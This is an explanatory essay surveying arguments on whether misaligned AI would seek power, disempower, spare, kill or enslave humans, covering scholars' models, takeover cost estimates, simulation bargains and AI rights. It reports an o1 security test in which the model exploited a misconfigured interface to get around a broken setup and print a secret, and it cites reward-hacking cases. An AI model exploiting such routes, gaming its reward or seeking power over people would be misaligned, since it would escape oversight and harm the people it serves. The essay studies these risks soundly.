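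Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or chooses in several stages. One is that she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The value she gives a gamble is an average over several futures, so it is seldom extreme, while the best of many options usually has an extreme value. Another is that she is more likely to make choices that lead to further choices, as in the game with prizes.

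Sia also tends to preserve her desires in many cases. Suppose she can keep them and choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new ones that will make her take A. She may care about the change itself, so taking A with new desires counts as a third possible future. She can reach the other two by keeping her desires. If the values she places on the three futures are independent and have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

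These biases do not amount to a desire for survival or wealth. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Since playing can lead to more choices, random goals make her more likely to play, other things being equal. Getting rid of humans might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. Even an action that a bias favours may be improbable. A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

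A defender can object that real goals have a structure that Gallow's random values lack. An agent that likes a million paperclips would probably prefer two million, so steel and energy are useful to it. The objection is reasonable, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goals. Gallow concludes that people need evidence about what future AI systems will want, if they will want anything.

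The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's control in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, an agent with any preferences at all is almost certain to choose it.

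Tarsney also considers wider definitions of power, which compare how much control an agent has regardless of which outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers all of another's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, plus others, random agents are at least as likely to choose it as the other position. They are more likely to choose it if it extends the relabelled lotteries in every direction.

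Survival fits this account fairly well. An agent that is still running can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Money and computing power fit if they help with any goal. Tarsney's results imply that some agents would give something up or take a risk to gain such advantages, but not how much they would give up.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one random agents would favour. Suppose there are four outcomes, and in one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

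An agent that finds three of the outcomes perfect and the fourth worthless would prefer the position that lets it rule out the fourth, because a perfect outcome is then certain, compared with at most 5/6 likely in the other position. An agent that finds only one outcome perfect would prefer the position that lets it raise that outcome's probability to 1/2, since the first position gives it only 1/3. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on what kind of goals agents tend to have.

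The thesis is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could offer an agent higher expected utility, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks the thesis might be of little use for predicting what AI systems would do in a world of many rivals, where seeking power was dangerous and even the strongest could not hope for absolute power. He does not argue that real systems will have random goals, but he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

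### How bad the goals would have to be

If AI systems' goals are not random, the argument has to rest on misalignment. Thorstad (2026) points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a disaster, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything people stand to lose.

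Training produces unwanted goals. Thorstad cites an agent that developers rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it reached places with plenty of keys. The worry is that the same failure in a far more capable system would be catastrophic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments.

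Thorstad replies that these examples come from very simple systems or from goals that leave out everything else people care about. He argues that language models already understand a great deal of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering. He expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer gross errors about what people want, and he knows of no existing failure severe enough to support the argument.

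The test is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan, but weak evidence about what an AI agent would do when its task conflicted with its moral knowledge. Experiments on existing models can examine that more directly. Defenders of the argument worry that a system could understand ethics well enough to write an excellent essay on why people should keep their freedom, yet have no motive to respect that freedom. A system hiding its goals would give the same answer as one that shared human values. Thorstad accepts that bad goals may be hard to detect, but says that this does not make catastrophic goals likely.

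Humans are another test of the thesis, since power is useful to them too, yet hardly any try to rule the world. Defenders reply that hardly any could, and that many who would refuse the chance care about other people and so are aligned in the relevant sense. But people also hold back for reasons unrelated to kindness, such as a dislike of attention, and an AI's motives might be just as mixed. Defenders answer that this would make the AI unpredictable rather than friendly. That is a fair reply to someone who expects AI to be safe, but if the AI is unpredictable, defenders cannot confidently predict that a misaligned one would seize power.

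Thorstad criticizes the existing arguments but does not claim to have proved that AI is safe. His doubts are a serious problem for the prediction of disempowerment by 2100, which needs every premise to be true. They are less of a problem for Carlsmith's estimate, which already includes a 60% chance that aligned systems will not be much harder to build than misaligned ones.

### From powerful AI to powerless people

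AI systems could become powerful without people losing anything. Bales thinks the step from AI power to human disempowerment has received too little attention. Instrumental convergence concerns the power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, while the patients who recover can do more as well. Bales objects that the simple argument for disempowerment, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, confuses this kind of power with illegitimate power over someone, which always has a victim. Instrumental convergence does not by itself give AI systems illegitimate power over people.

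In a similar example from Tarsney, some friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, and each would give way if another suggested something else. Each then has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody has lost any power. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

Bales describes two ways AI power could lead to human disempowerment. AI systems might seek power over people to use their work or to stop them from interfering. Or they might leave people alone but take resources that people need, or change the world in ways that make it harder to live in.

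Controlling people makes sense for an AI only within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. AI may pass through this zone if it improves gradually. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need or fear it.

Even within the zone, an AI would have reason to use force only if it worked better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to invade them. An AI that attacked people would risk being shut down, and people could defend themselves with the AI systems they still controlled or ally with its rivals. Trade can also give one side power over the other, but Bales thinks the case for disempowerment through trade is more complicated.

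An AI might want land or energy from people who were neither useful nor dangerous to it, so whether it would take resources depends on the scope of its goals, not on the Goldilocks zone. A system that only has to advise within the next minute on whether to buy a particular share needs few resources, but if the goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, more resources always help. Only broad goals like this, pursued without restraint, would give a system much reason to take almost everything or to control the whole of civilisation.

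Bales allows that many systems with modest goals could together do great damage. If seizing control were easy enough, a group of them might even agree to do it jointly and use it to pursue all their goals, but that would require enormous power and close coordination.

More radical disempowerment would require AI to have more power. To take nearly everything people have, some AI systems would need broad goals that people had failed to steer towards human welfare. They would also need to be much more capable than people at many important tasks, and probably more numerous. People would need to have already given them a good deal of power. Bales concedes that Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect such systems, have a relatively strong case if their assumptions hold. But he finds the existing support for those assumptions speculative, and guesses that AI will not seek power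 insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

Someone who shares these doubts could accept most of Carlsmith's figures but lower the 40% probability he gave that the problem would grow until all of humanity had lost power. Lowering it to 10% would reduce his overall estimate from 5.1% to about 1.3%.

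## Whether an AI in power would have reason to spare humans

Assume now that AI systems hold decisive power, so that no army, court or off switch can stop them. What becomes of people then depends on what the systems want. An AI has reason to spare people if

V + B > R + T

V is the value the AI places on people for their own sake, and B is any benefit they bring it. R is what the AI could achieve with the resources needed to keep people, and T is how much it expects them to harm its plans. The AI measures all four against its own goals. Most disputes about whether humans would survive are about V, because many writers on both sides expect B to be close to zero and R to be tiny.

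### What it would cost to leave the Earth alone

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, its share of the Sun's output is

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

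The Earth receives about one watt in every 2.2 billion that the Sun emits, so a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

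In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the sunlight figure to argue against the optimists. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune comes to $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do so. If V and B are both zero, any positive R is enough for an AI not to spare humans. If an AI did value people, it could keep them alive even in a small solar system.

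Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that size alone would protect people, but it does not show that people would die, because by the same arithmetic a very small V could save them.

People might try to buy their $77 worth of sunlight, but they would have to offer something the AI could not produce more cheaply with that sunlight itself. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries go on existing and keep their land. Yudkowsky points out that the law did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, since a horse's work did not always pay for its hay.

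*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are almost never the best way for an AI to achieve its goals. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted diverse opinions, it could design minds that differed from one another more than people do and used less energy. Human labour would also have to compete with alternatives the AI could design.

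Soares makes the rest of the case for pessimism in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn all life on Earth for fuel. Even if it didn't, the Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all of it would yield less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. This fuel would matter mainly at the start, when an AI in a hurry had little else to burn.

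Sparing humans would probably set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. An AI civilisation that expanded its industry as fast as possible could boil the oceans or wreck the climate long before it had enclosed the Sun, and avoiding this would slow it down. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so any delay loses some resources, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of what the AI could eventually use.

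That leaves the threat humans would pose. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on the essay answers that several superintelligent guards for every human would need little energy compared with what people use, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The commenter is probably right about an AI whose power is secure. But while an AI is still fighting for control, T could be large, and many people could die before the AI was secure enough to be generous.

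An AI with modest wants might not enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also argues that training on hard problems produces persistence. In a security test of OpenAI's model o1, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret it was looking for. The model persisted at an assigned task, which is different from wanting unlimited energy. Yudkowsky's commercial argument is stronger because it requires only one ambitious system among many, although modest systems that already held decisive power could stop anyone from building it.

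### Whether a trace of concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares's essay that its argument about resources missed the main issue. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Even a very faint wish for people to live, or to die, would matter more than that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend more than that on preserving nature, respecting gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it would not care about people at all.

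Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has been able to study, and they care a little about weaker creatures. Sceptics answer that this kindness came from peculiarities of human evolution, such as life in small groups where reputation mattered. But the many things that made humans kind also suggest that kindness can arise in many ways. AI training adds other possible sources, since models learn from the writing of people who care about others, and developers reward them for being considerate. The human example cannot settle how common kindness is among intelligent beings, but it makes it hard to justify confidence that AIs would have none.

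Greenblatt put rough probabilities on the argument, assuming that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the systems might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, be locked in an industrial race with one another, or never get round to such a minor aim. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

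A stronger motive could also save people, so Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction at 15%. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want people dead and 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of about 25%. On average, he expects about half of all people to die. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The figures are mainly useful for showing that someone can expect a takeover to kill billions without expecting it to kill everyone.

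In notes from 2026, John Clark Levin doubts there is much middle ground between human survival and extinction. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. He compares the outcomes to airliner accidents, which mostly kill nobody. Of those that do kill, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill about a third or half of the passengers. If an AI takes over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. His point about resistance is good if the AI is still vulnerable. If it is strong enough to disarm people without killing them, their anger adds little to T, and even faint concern for them could still decide the outcome.

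The most serious objection to the small-concern argument is that the AI might care about something other than the humans who already exist. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he does not count as sparing anyone. People who protect wilderness might likewise re-engineer it to stop animals from suffering, leaving something the original animals would not recognise. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects most concern left over from failed training to be satisfied by crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock.

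Even an AI that cared about actual people might care too little to give them much. Greenblatt thinks the AI could preserve the Earth's environment for less than a billionth of its resources, but it could save more by destroying the environment and keeping people in a shelter. It might save most by uploading them, which means scanning their brains and running the copies as software. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads would take about a trillionth of its resources. An AI willing to devote only a hundredth of a billionth of its resources to people might therefore upload them, whether or not they agreed. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their considered wishes or rewires them into someone very different, so his estimates already include some of these outcomes.

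A defender of the small-concern argument can reply that someone who wants to help a creature usually stops when it objects. An AI that cared what people wanted, and not just that human-like things existed, could ask them. Most people would ask not to be killed or remade, and the AI could leave them alone without a deep theory of human values. This reply works only if the AI's concern includes respect for people's wishes, though perhaps a very small amount of such concern would be enough.

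### An AI that cannot rule out a test

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it suspected it was being tested. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops this idea in detail and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If humanity, or a species like it, succeeded at alignment and settled much of the universe, it could run many simulations of societies about to build their first powerful AI. These simulations could be realistic enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over.

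If a simulated AI takes power, spares the people and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets to use as it likes. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on. An AI that takes over in the real world cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. If it assigns probability p to being in one of this kind, then by sparing the Earth it gains 10p planets on average and loses 1 − p. It should therefore spare the Earth if p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With a reward of a thousand planets, a probability of 0.1% would be enough.

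The AI has to bind itself early, before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. It could later learn that it was in the real world and still be unable to harm people. Matolcsi concedes that today's humans could not build a convincing enough simulation, so the offer has to come from a far more powerful future civilisation.

Soares objects that such civilisations may be too rare to offer an AI enough to spare humans. On one interpretation of quantum physics, history constantly branches, and humanity might succeed in some branches. But if success from here needed 75 separate quantum coincidences, each with even odds, it would happen in about one branch in 40 billion trillion. Even if the survivors traded away everything they owned, they could then hardly secure a single star for the humans in the branches that failed. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and argues that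 the count should include histories that diverged 200 years ago as well as those that diverge today.

Soares also suspects that the survivors would find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi answers that only a few people would need to give theirs up, and says he would be one of them. A deeper difficulty is that simulators could have any number of motives. Some might reward an AI for cruelty, for speed or for ignoring offers like this one, so an AI would need a reason to give more weight to the friendly ones. Matolcsi argues that descendants of humanity would be especially likely to simulate this moment in history. That is plausible, but human survival would then depend on the probabilities an alien mind assigns to simulators it has never observed.

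### Rights that make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose changing the incentives before either side has won. They argue that people and AI systems with human-level abilities and conflicting goals would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, so each would try to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though both would end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

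Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI that could keep what it earned would have something to lose in a war, and many small deals over a long time could be worth more to both sides than victory. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to keep humans safe.

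Trade could give an AI a reason to keep the peace if the AI expects the trade to last long enough. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 unit a year to an AI, while an attack would end the trade and have an even chance of gaining the AI 20 units. The attack is worth 10 units on average, so peace is better if the AI expects the trade to last more than ten years. If the attack were certain to succeed, the trade would have to last more than twenty years. If the trade were also worth only a tenth as much, it would have to last more than two hundred. As an AI becomes more capable, peace becomes less attractive because the AI is more likely to win and can make for itself more of what people offer.

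*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this objection to any bargain with a future superintelligence. Once the AI is strong enough, nobody can punish it for breaking its word. It is also unlikely to have a human sense of honour, which seems to have evolved because a good reputation helped people who dealt with one another repeatedly. Europeans had a sense of honour and still broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist.

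Yudkowsky and Soares accept that very capable agents might make binding deals by inspecting each other's minds. Their institute designed a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and proved that two such programs cooperate. But people cannot read an AI's workings well enough to check what it will do after it becomes far more intelligent, and a sincere promise from the AI does not solve this problem. A young AI might mean its promise and later feel no more bound by it than an adult feels bound by a promise made at the age of four.

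Other critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law could give AI systems rights and still let people switch them off. They distinguish deletion from suspension, which a system could survive because its state is saved. The law already permits quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment for people with full rights. They also suggest that a system facing deletion would resist suspension, while one with secure rights might submit to it.

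These proposals are more promising as ways to avoid a takeover than as protection after one. A contract with an AI, or an order to suspend it, protects people only while someone can enforce court decisions. If AI systems already hold decisive power, they can keep the legal system or discard it. They might keep it to settle disputes among themselves, and people might benefit if seizing human property would make every AI's property less secure. But AI systems could also agree on rules that protected only one another.

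### Maternal care

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed aiming for a much larger V. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI systems submissive would fail because they would be much smarter than people. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore argued that developers should try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts, although he did not know how to do this.

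*Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) points out that some of the earliest science fiction about long-term relations with machines portrayed them as caregivers. The advantage of Hinton's version of this idea is that a superintelligence with an instinct to care for people would not want to remove it, even if it could rewrite itself completely, because most goals give an agent a reason to preserve them.

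The same reasoning would preserve a faulty instinct. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because a gaping mouth and begging calls trigger the warbler's urge to feed. If training gave an AI an urge to look after whatever seemed helpless and grateful, the AI might find or build something that fitted that description better than people do. Hinton's proposal identifies a good goal for alignment research but doesn't include a method for achieving it.

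Even if Hinton's proposal worked, people would be in the position of infants. Good parents overrule a small child's wishes every day. They give up this power as the child grows up, but humanity might never grow up in relation to a superintelligence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Anyone who shares Pettit's view of freedom would also object, because a baby's influence over its mother lasts only as long as her love does. People who mainly want their children to live may still think this a good outcome.

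### What the treatment of animals suggests

Humans already hold decisive power over other animals, and the results vary widely. Pets do well because people love them. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) contrasts his two dogs, which get food, healthcare and play without having to work, with their wolf ancestors, which hunted, formed packs and took risks. But people bred dogs to suit themselves. Pugs struggle to breathe because people liked flat faces, and many owners neuter animals they love. An AI that cared about humans as much as owners care about their pets might still redesign humans or decide how many there should be.

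Livestock survive because they are useful, but that kind of survival can be worth little. Chickens outnumber humans, but most live briefly in crowded sheds. Soares expects the number of cows to collapse if people learn to make meat without them, just as the number of horses fell when cars replaced them. Most of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. A species kept for its usefulness is safe only until its keeper finds a better substitute, unless the keeper also values it for other reasons.

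The concern for animals behind zoos and conservation laws is often for the species rather than the individual. A zoo can preserve a species with a few hundred animals, and conservationists sometimes kill healthy animals to protect a rarer kind. An AI that valued humanity in this way might be content with a few thousand people in an enclosure. Animals that lose their habitat to farms and roads are closest to the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Like the gorillas, they suffer because people want their land, although many of those people would pay something to save a species once they heard it was dying out.

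So the analogy supports Christiano's point that a powerful species can care about weaker ones without gaining anything from it. It also supports his critics, because that concern is patchy, often gives way to small conveniences and seldom takes the form the weaker species would choose. Other species also get some protection from the fact that humans need breathable air and a mild climate too. Machines, by contrast, could run in conditions that would kill every human.

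The clearest flaw in the analogy, as with the chimpanzees, is that no animal built or trained humans. Developers deliberately try to make AI systems care about humans by choosing what the systems learn from, testing them and rejecting versions that behave badly. AI systems also train on an enormous written record of what people value and what they would hate, whereas animals left humans no such record. People therefore have a chance to shape AI that no animal had to shape humans, but they may not use it well. Evolution gave humans some sympathy for other mammals, which have similar bodies and feel pain in similar ways, but an AI might have no equivalent sympathy for humans unless its training supplied it.

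## Enslavement and whether machines would want human labour

An AI that kept humans alive because they were useful, as people keep livestock, might put them to work. Whether this would be enslavement depends on how it got them to work and whether they could leave.

### What counts as enslavement

The 1926 Slavery Convention counts a person as enslaved if someone exercises any of the powers of ownership over them. *Slavery Convention* (Allain), a legal history of the treaty, notes that the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court adopts essentially the same definition. Because states generally no longer recognise property in people, courts can't rely on proof of legal ownership. *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*, which a network of scholars adopted in 2012, instead direct courts to look for control "tantamount to possession". Someone has this control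 when they treat a person much as an owner treats a thing and take away much of that person's liberty for an indefinite time, in order to exploit them.

Enslavement by AI would combine control like an owner's, forced work and no way to leave. An AI would not need legal title to its workers, since under the guidelines slavery depends on the substance of the relationship.

Forced labour is a wider category than slavery. It covers any work that someone extracts by threatening a penalty, and it becomes slavery only when the control amounts to possession. A serf has to live and work on another person's land and cannot change that status, even if the landowner pays. The workers in Bales's factory town, who cannot refuse to work for the AI, could therefore be forced labourers or slaves even with good wages. If the AI punished refusal, their work would be forced labour. If it also stopped them from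 leaving, and could hand them to another machine or discard them once they wore out, they would be slaves.

Humans in a comfortable enclosure would be captives, and on Pettit's view unfree, but not slaves in this sense if nobody made them work. Similarly, one international judgment quoted by the Case Matrix Network finds no enslavement where the control has some purpose other than using a person as property, and another holds that imprisonment alone is not enough. An AI that bred its humans and gave them away, as people do with dogs, would come closer to the legal definition even if it never wanted work from them.

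People who rely on machines for clean water are slaves only if someone uses that reliance to compel them. A person who takes orders from an AI for pay is an employee if they could quit and live some other way.

### When force would pay

For an AI to enslave people for their labour, it must need something done, humans must be the cheapest way to do it, and force must work better than payment or persuasion. Suppose a paid worker produces goods worth y for a wage w. A forced worker produces goods worth f, costs s to keep alive and costs g to guard. An AI that cared only about the proceeds would use force if

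f − s − g > y − w

and if the left side was above zero. Say the paid worker produces 10 for a wage of 8, while the forced one produces 7, eats 3 and takes 1 to guard. Force then yields 3 and payment only 2. If the wage falls to 4, payment yields 6 and force is a waste.

This fits the history fairly well. Landowners had the most to gain from tying workers down where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, because free workers could demand high wages or leave to farm for themselves. Slavery in the American South was profitable for the owners, so nobody can dismiss the scenario by arguing that forced labour never pays.

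Capable AI could watch every worker all day very cheaply, which would lower the cost of guarding, g. But it would also make labour abundant, which would lower the wage, w, and when wages are low, enslaving people saves little compared with hiring them. If AI became so cheap that a person's work was worth less than their food, enslaving them would lose money even if they needed no guarding. This narrows Bales's "Goldilocks zone", because human work is most valuable when AI systems are least able to hold people by force.

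### What a human worker costs

A human body running on 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 2,000 kilocalories. That much electricity costs 36 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Food is a much less efficient way to deliver energy, because crops store roughly 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels convert about 20%. With solar panels, the land that feeds one person could therefore supply around 2,000 watts of electricity.

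Humans are a very poor source of mechanical power. A fit labourer can sustain about 75 watts over an eight-hour day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, which an electric motor delivers for about ten cents. The worker also sleeps for a third of the time, needs a mild climate and takes at least fifteen years to raise.

By some estimates, the human brain uses far less energy than current AI chips for the same amount of computation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and it runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ and draws up to 700 watts, so matching a brain on this measure would take between ten and a thousand chips. But an AI doesn't have to match the whole brain to do a particular job, and AI agents already write software well without doing so. The comparison matters more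 for seeing, balancing and handling objects, which are effortless for people but hard for machines. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if automating physical work takes enough computing power, people could keep doing that work for a long time.

The price of robots no longer does much to protect human workers from being replaced. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid due for delivery in 2026. If it lasted three years and could work twenty hours a day, it would cost 91 cents an hour, excluding electricity and repairs. On the same assumptions, a smaller humanoid that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree announced in July 2025 for $5,900 would cost 27 cents an hour. A person kept at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day and made to work ten hours a day would cost 30 cents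 an hour, plus the expense of guards.

Humans still have the advantage in ability. 1X planned to have remote human operators guide its NEO robot through chores it could not yet do alone, so those chores would still need human labour. Humans are probably still the cheapest option for much fiddly physical work, but this depends on a gap in robot skill that many companies are trying to close.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

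Economists often argue that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose an AI-run machine and a person can each make computer chips or clean rooms.

| | Chips per hour | Rooms per hour | Chips given up to clean one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up five chips for every room it cleans, while the person gives up half a chip. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cleaning. If the machine's owner pays three chips per room, the person earns six chips an hour instead of making one, and the owner saves two chips on each room. Any price between half a chip and five chips per room leaves both better off.

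The owner will pay the person at most ten chips an hour, because above that wage the owner would use the machine. Suppose the person needs four chips for food and shelter for every hour worked. If the machine improves and can clean 100 rooms an hour, each room takes only one chip's worth of its time, and the owner will pay the person at most two chips an hour. The person cannot live on that wage, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning and both sides still gain from the trade.

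If the machine instead gets better at chips, making 1,000 an hour and still cleaning only 20 rooms, the highest possible wage rises to 100 chips. The economist Noah Smith relies on this effect in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, the same computing power could produce $1,000 of value doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's. It makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the medical work to a human doctor, even one who produces only $200. As long as computing power is limited, Smith argues, people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes. But he recognises that people need energy and land, though not computing power, and if AI's owners bid up the price of those, people could decline as horses did. He favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres may use.

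Restrepo works out what happens when AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage settles at or below

W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replicate the worker's hardest-to-automate task, and A is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. Nobody will pay a person more than the machine alternative costs. One might expect people and AI to specialise in different work, as trading countries do, but Restrepo points out that an economy cannot keep growing if some essential task depends on a fixed number of people. AI ends up doing all the essential tasks, though people may do some of them too.

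In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. At the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. Restrepo cites an estimate that all computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴, in which case people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power.

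Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is gloomier because it includes resources that investment cannot increase, such as land. Let output be

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where A is now the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, and W is land. If AI multiplies labour and capital by n while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves them, and technology would have to double to make up the loss. It may well do so for years, but there are physical limits to how far it can improve. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors became scarcer. Once AI can do all the work, the floor is the AI's running cost, which could be less than a person's food. The essay's author guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages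 falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

Low wages would not have to mean hunger, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Human work also would not all lose its value at once. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms keep hiring people who are good at coordinating teams of AI systems, but offer some other workers less than they could get elsewhere.

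An AI might keep human slaves even if their work was worth only slightly more than their upkeep. If their work was worth less than that, the AI would have no economic reason to keep them, and people would have to fear neglect instead.

### Humans hired by AI agents

AI agents already need people for physical jobs such as deliveries, taking photographs and attending events, and can hire them through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. An agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays once it is done. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* quotes the site's slogan, "AI needs your body". According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, and the agents usually worked for a company or developer.

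The site offered far less work than its sign-ups suggest. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports finding 303 public listings on 20 February, offering 12,049 places at a median of $25 each. People had filed more than 50,000 applications, but requesters had filled only about 295 places. Nine listings, mostly campaigns to drum up activity on social media, accounted for two-thirds of the filled places. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no place filled. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) describes an early test job that offered $40 for collecting a parcel. Thirty people applied, but nobody completed it. A reporter for Ars Technica spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing.

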